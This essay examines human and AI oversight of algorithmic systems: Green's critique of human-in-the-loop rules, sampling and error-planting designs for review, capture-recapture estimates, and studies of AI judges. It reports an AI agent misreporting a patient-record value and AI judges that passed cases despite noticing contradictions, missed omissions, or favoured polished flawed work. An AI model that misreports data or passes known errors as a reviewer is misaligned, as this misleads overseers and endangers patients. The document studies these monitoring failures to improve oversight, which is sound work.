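The legal scholar Ben Green thinks many rules requiring human oversight of algorithms do harm. Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. Police in London judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention.

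A rule that allows an algorithm as long as someone oversees it gives false comfort if people oversee algorithms badly. It can also shift blame to the overseers. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although others had chosen to buy and use the system.

Green's clearest example is a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which let judges consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their own discretion. The score is only worth using if it changes some sentences, and when it does, the judge's discretion won't reliably remove its errors. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and would forbid its use until the public has reviewed and approved the justification. Spatola (2026),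 in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that US policymakers are again making a human in the loop their default answer.

Laux accepts much of this diagnosis, though he notes that researchers still debate the evidence on bias. He supports requiring proof that oversight works where there is a usable benchmark, such as deaths or injuries. Such proof is harder to provide for fundamental rights because people disagree about what counts as a fair decision. A confident written justification may therefore hide a choice that people should have debated.

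Some overseers do help. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Pennsylvania's Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of its errors. The suppliers who could adjust a credit model's limits also improved on it. These cases support testing each oversight arrangement and weaken any general claim that people make poor overseers.

Green's criticism applies mainly to people who judge one output at a time, which is how the article defines human oversight. A reviewer with the power to keep a whole system out of use is much closer to what Green proposes. But Green's remedy could also turn into paperwork. Agencies can learn to write persuasive justifications, as cloud providers learned to write security plans. Public approval won't stop a bad system unless someone involved can recognise weak evidence.

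### Choosing which outputs to review

The most obvious objection to expert review is the cost of staffing it. If an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a day and each takes two minutes to check, full review takes 333 hours a day, which would occupy about 48 people for seven hours each.

Checking a sample takes much less time than checking every output. With an error rate of 0.5 percent, the system makes 50 errors in 10,000 outputs a day. A random sample of 500 outputs takes about 17 hours to check and contains 2.5 errors on average, but on about one day in 12 it contains none. If the organisation instead checks the 500 outputs with the highest risk scores, and 5 percent of those are wrong, the sample contains 25 errors, half the day's total, and takes the same time to check.

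The calculation assumes that the risk score concentrates errors tenfold. A score based on past failures may rate new kinds of failure as low risk, and nobody would look at them, so the organisation should keep part of the sample random. At 100 random outputs a day, reviewers would check 3,000 in a month and expect 15 errors. If they noticed all 15, the true error rate would plausibly lie between 0.3 and 0.8 percent. This sample is large enough to detect a tripling of the error rate, but not a rise of a tenth.

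### Estimating what reviewers miss

Reviewers will miss some errors. Planting errors in their ordinary work, as Ghafouri did with the AI judges, can show what share they catch. Five a day for 40 days gives 200 planted errors. If the reviewers find 130, their catch rate is 65 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 58 to 72 percent. At that rate, they would catch about 16 of the 25 real errors in the risk-based sample. If review costs $100 an hour, each error caught would cost roughly $100, or about $1,000 with a random sample. Either cost is low for catching a wrong drug dose but high for catching a clumsy sentence in a letter.

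The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones and reviewers can't tell which are which. Experts can plant only the kinds of failure that someone has already imagined, so the catch rate for new kinds is probably lower. The interval also assumes that reviewers catch or miss each error independently. If one careless reviewer causes most of the misses, the true uncertainty is larger. Somebody also has to remove every planted error before it reaches a patient or customer.

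Two reviewers can estimate the number of missed errors without planting any. Both check the same outputs without talking to each other. Say the first finds 40 errors and the second 30, with 20 in common. The second found half of the first reviewer's errors, so the best guess is that the second finds half of all errors. Finding 30 then implies a total of 60:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 remain unfound.

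This calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently, that every error is equally easy to find and that everything they report really is an error. The second assumption is rarely true. If the outputs contained another 40 errors that neither reviewer could see, the counts would be the same, but 50 errors would remain instead of 10. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum.

Disagreement between experts, a common objection to expert review, is useful in a search for errors. These two reviewers agreed on only 20 of the 50 errors, but the second found 10 errors that the first had missed. Such disagreement would be a serious problem if each were deciding alone whether to refuse a loan. Organisations can let reviewers search in their own ways and use a written scale to decide how serious each finding is.

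### AI models as reviewers

Experts are also scarce, but an AI model could check all 10,000 outputs. One of the two best judges in Ghafouri's experiment, Google's Gemma 3 27B, caught 85 percent of the planted errors and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of correct records. At those rates, a model would flag about 42 of the 50 errors and some 300 correct outputs. People could check all the flagged outputs in about 11 hours, which is less time than the risk-based sample takes, and they would see more of the errors.

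Real errors may be subtler than planted ones, and the simulated tasks were short. But all six judges were open-weight models, so stronger models would probably catch more. When an agent misreported a value from the patient's record, a majority of the judges caught the error only 35 percent of the time. In 9 of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri examined, the judge had identified a contradiction with the record but still passed the case. MedGemma, a version of Gemma with medical training, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, which none of the other judges did.

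AI reviewers are especially bad at noticing what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of clinical notes, one of them flawed, and asked AI judges to score each note against a transcript of the consultation. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, depending on the design. When a fact was missing, they did so in 50 to 63 percent, little better than a coin toss. Rewording the instructions barely helped. Detection improved when the model first wrote its own checklist of facts from the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but even the better version found only 37 percent of notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so human reviewers may be most useful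 for catching omissions.

Polish can also mislead AI reviewers. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. They missed many of the flaws and tended to reward detailed, conventional procedures even when those contained the flaw. The same weakness could lead AI reviewers to favor a vendor whose documentation is well written.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems to, because they make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, although nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. The panel was worth about two independent votes. A standard formula gives this number for *n* judges whose errors have an average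 correlation of *r*:

independent votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli's panel included older models such as GPT-4o, but newer ones seem to share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker open-weight models made the panel more independent, but a majority vote of the three strong models was still slightly more accurate than the mixed panel.

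Shared mistakes would make the two-reviewer estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 errors and each of two AI reviewers misses 40. If their misses also had a correlation of 0.56, they would miss about 29 of the same errors. They would find 71 between them, with 49 in common, and the formula would put the total at 73. The organisation would believe that two errors remained when there were 29. The correlation comes from a different task, so these numbers are only illustrative, but agreement between two AI models is weak evidence that no errors remain.

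There is less evidence on whether an AI reviewer shares the blind spots of the system it reviews. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 43 percent of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 57 percent. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different model. Song could not verify some of the records, and because the errors were planted, the study doesn't show whether a model overlooks mistakes it makes itself. After accounting for the type of error, Ghafouri found no sign that judges favoured agents from their own model family.

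For now, a sensible arrangement is to have an AI reviewer read everything and have people check what it flags, along with a random sample of what it passes. That sample is the only part of the review that could reveal a blind spot the reviewer shares with the system it reviews. Small hospitals and banks without their own experts could share a team to check the sample.

### Experts with interests of their own

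A reviewer can have reasons to approve a bad system or refuse a good one. Long contact with a vendor, or the hope of a job there, may make a reviewer lenient. Planted errors also help detect this, because a reviewer who has stopped looking, for whatever reason, will miss them.

Reviewers can also have a professional stake in refusing a system, though this gets less attention. Doctors who decide whether software may renew prescriptions, for example, are judging something that could take over part of their profession's work. Their objections may be correct, as the Utah board's may have been, but the people who depend on the decision are entitled to some check on them. One check is to include systems or outputs known to be good among those under review and count how many the reviewer rejects.

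Reviewers should also have to give written reasons for a refusal, and applicants should be able to appeal to experts from another institution. A panel can limit the influence of any one member's interests, especially if it includes a statistician and a patient representative. Laux cautions that groups can amplify their members' errors as well as correct them, and that two people are usually too few to gain much from combining their judgments. If a panel from a single profession refuses a system, and similar hospitals then use it for two years without the predicted harm, the hospital should have different reviewers reconsider the decision.
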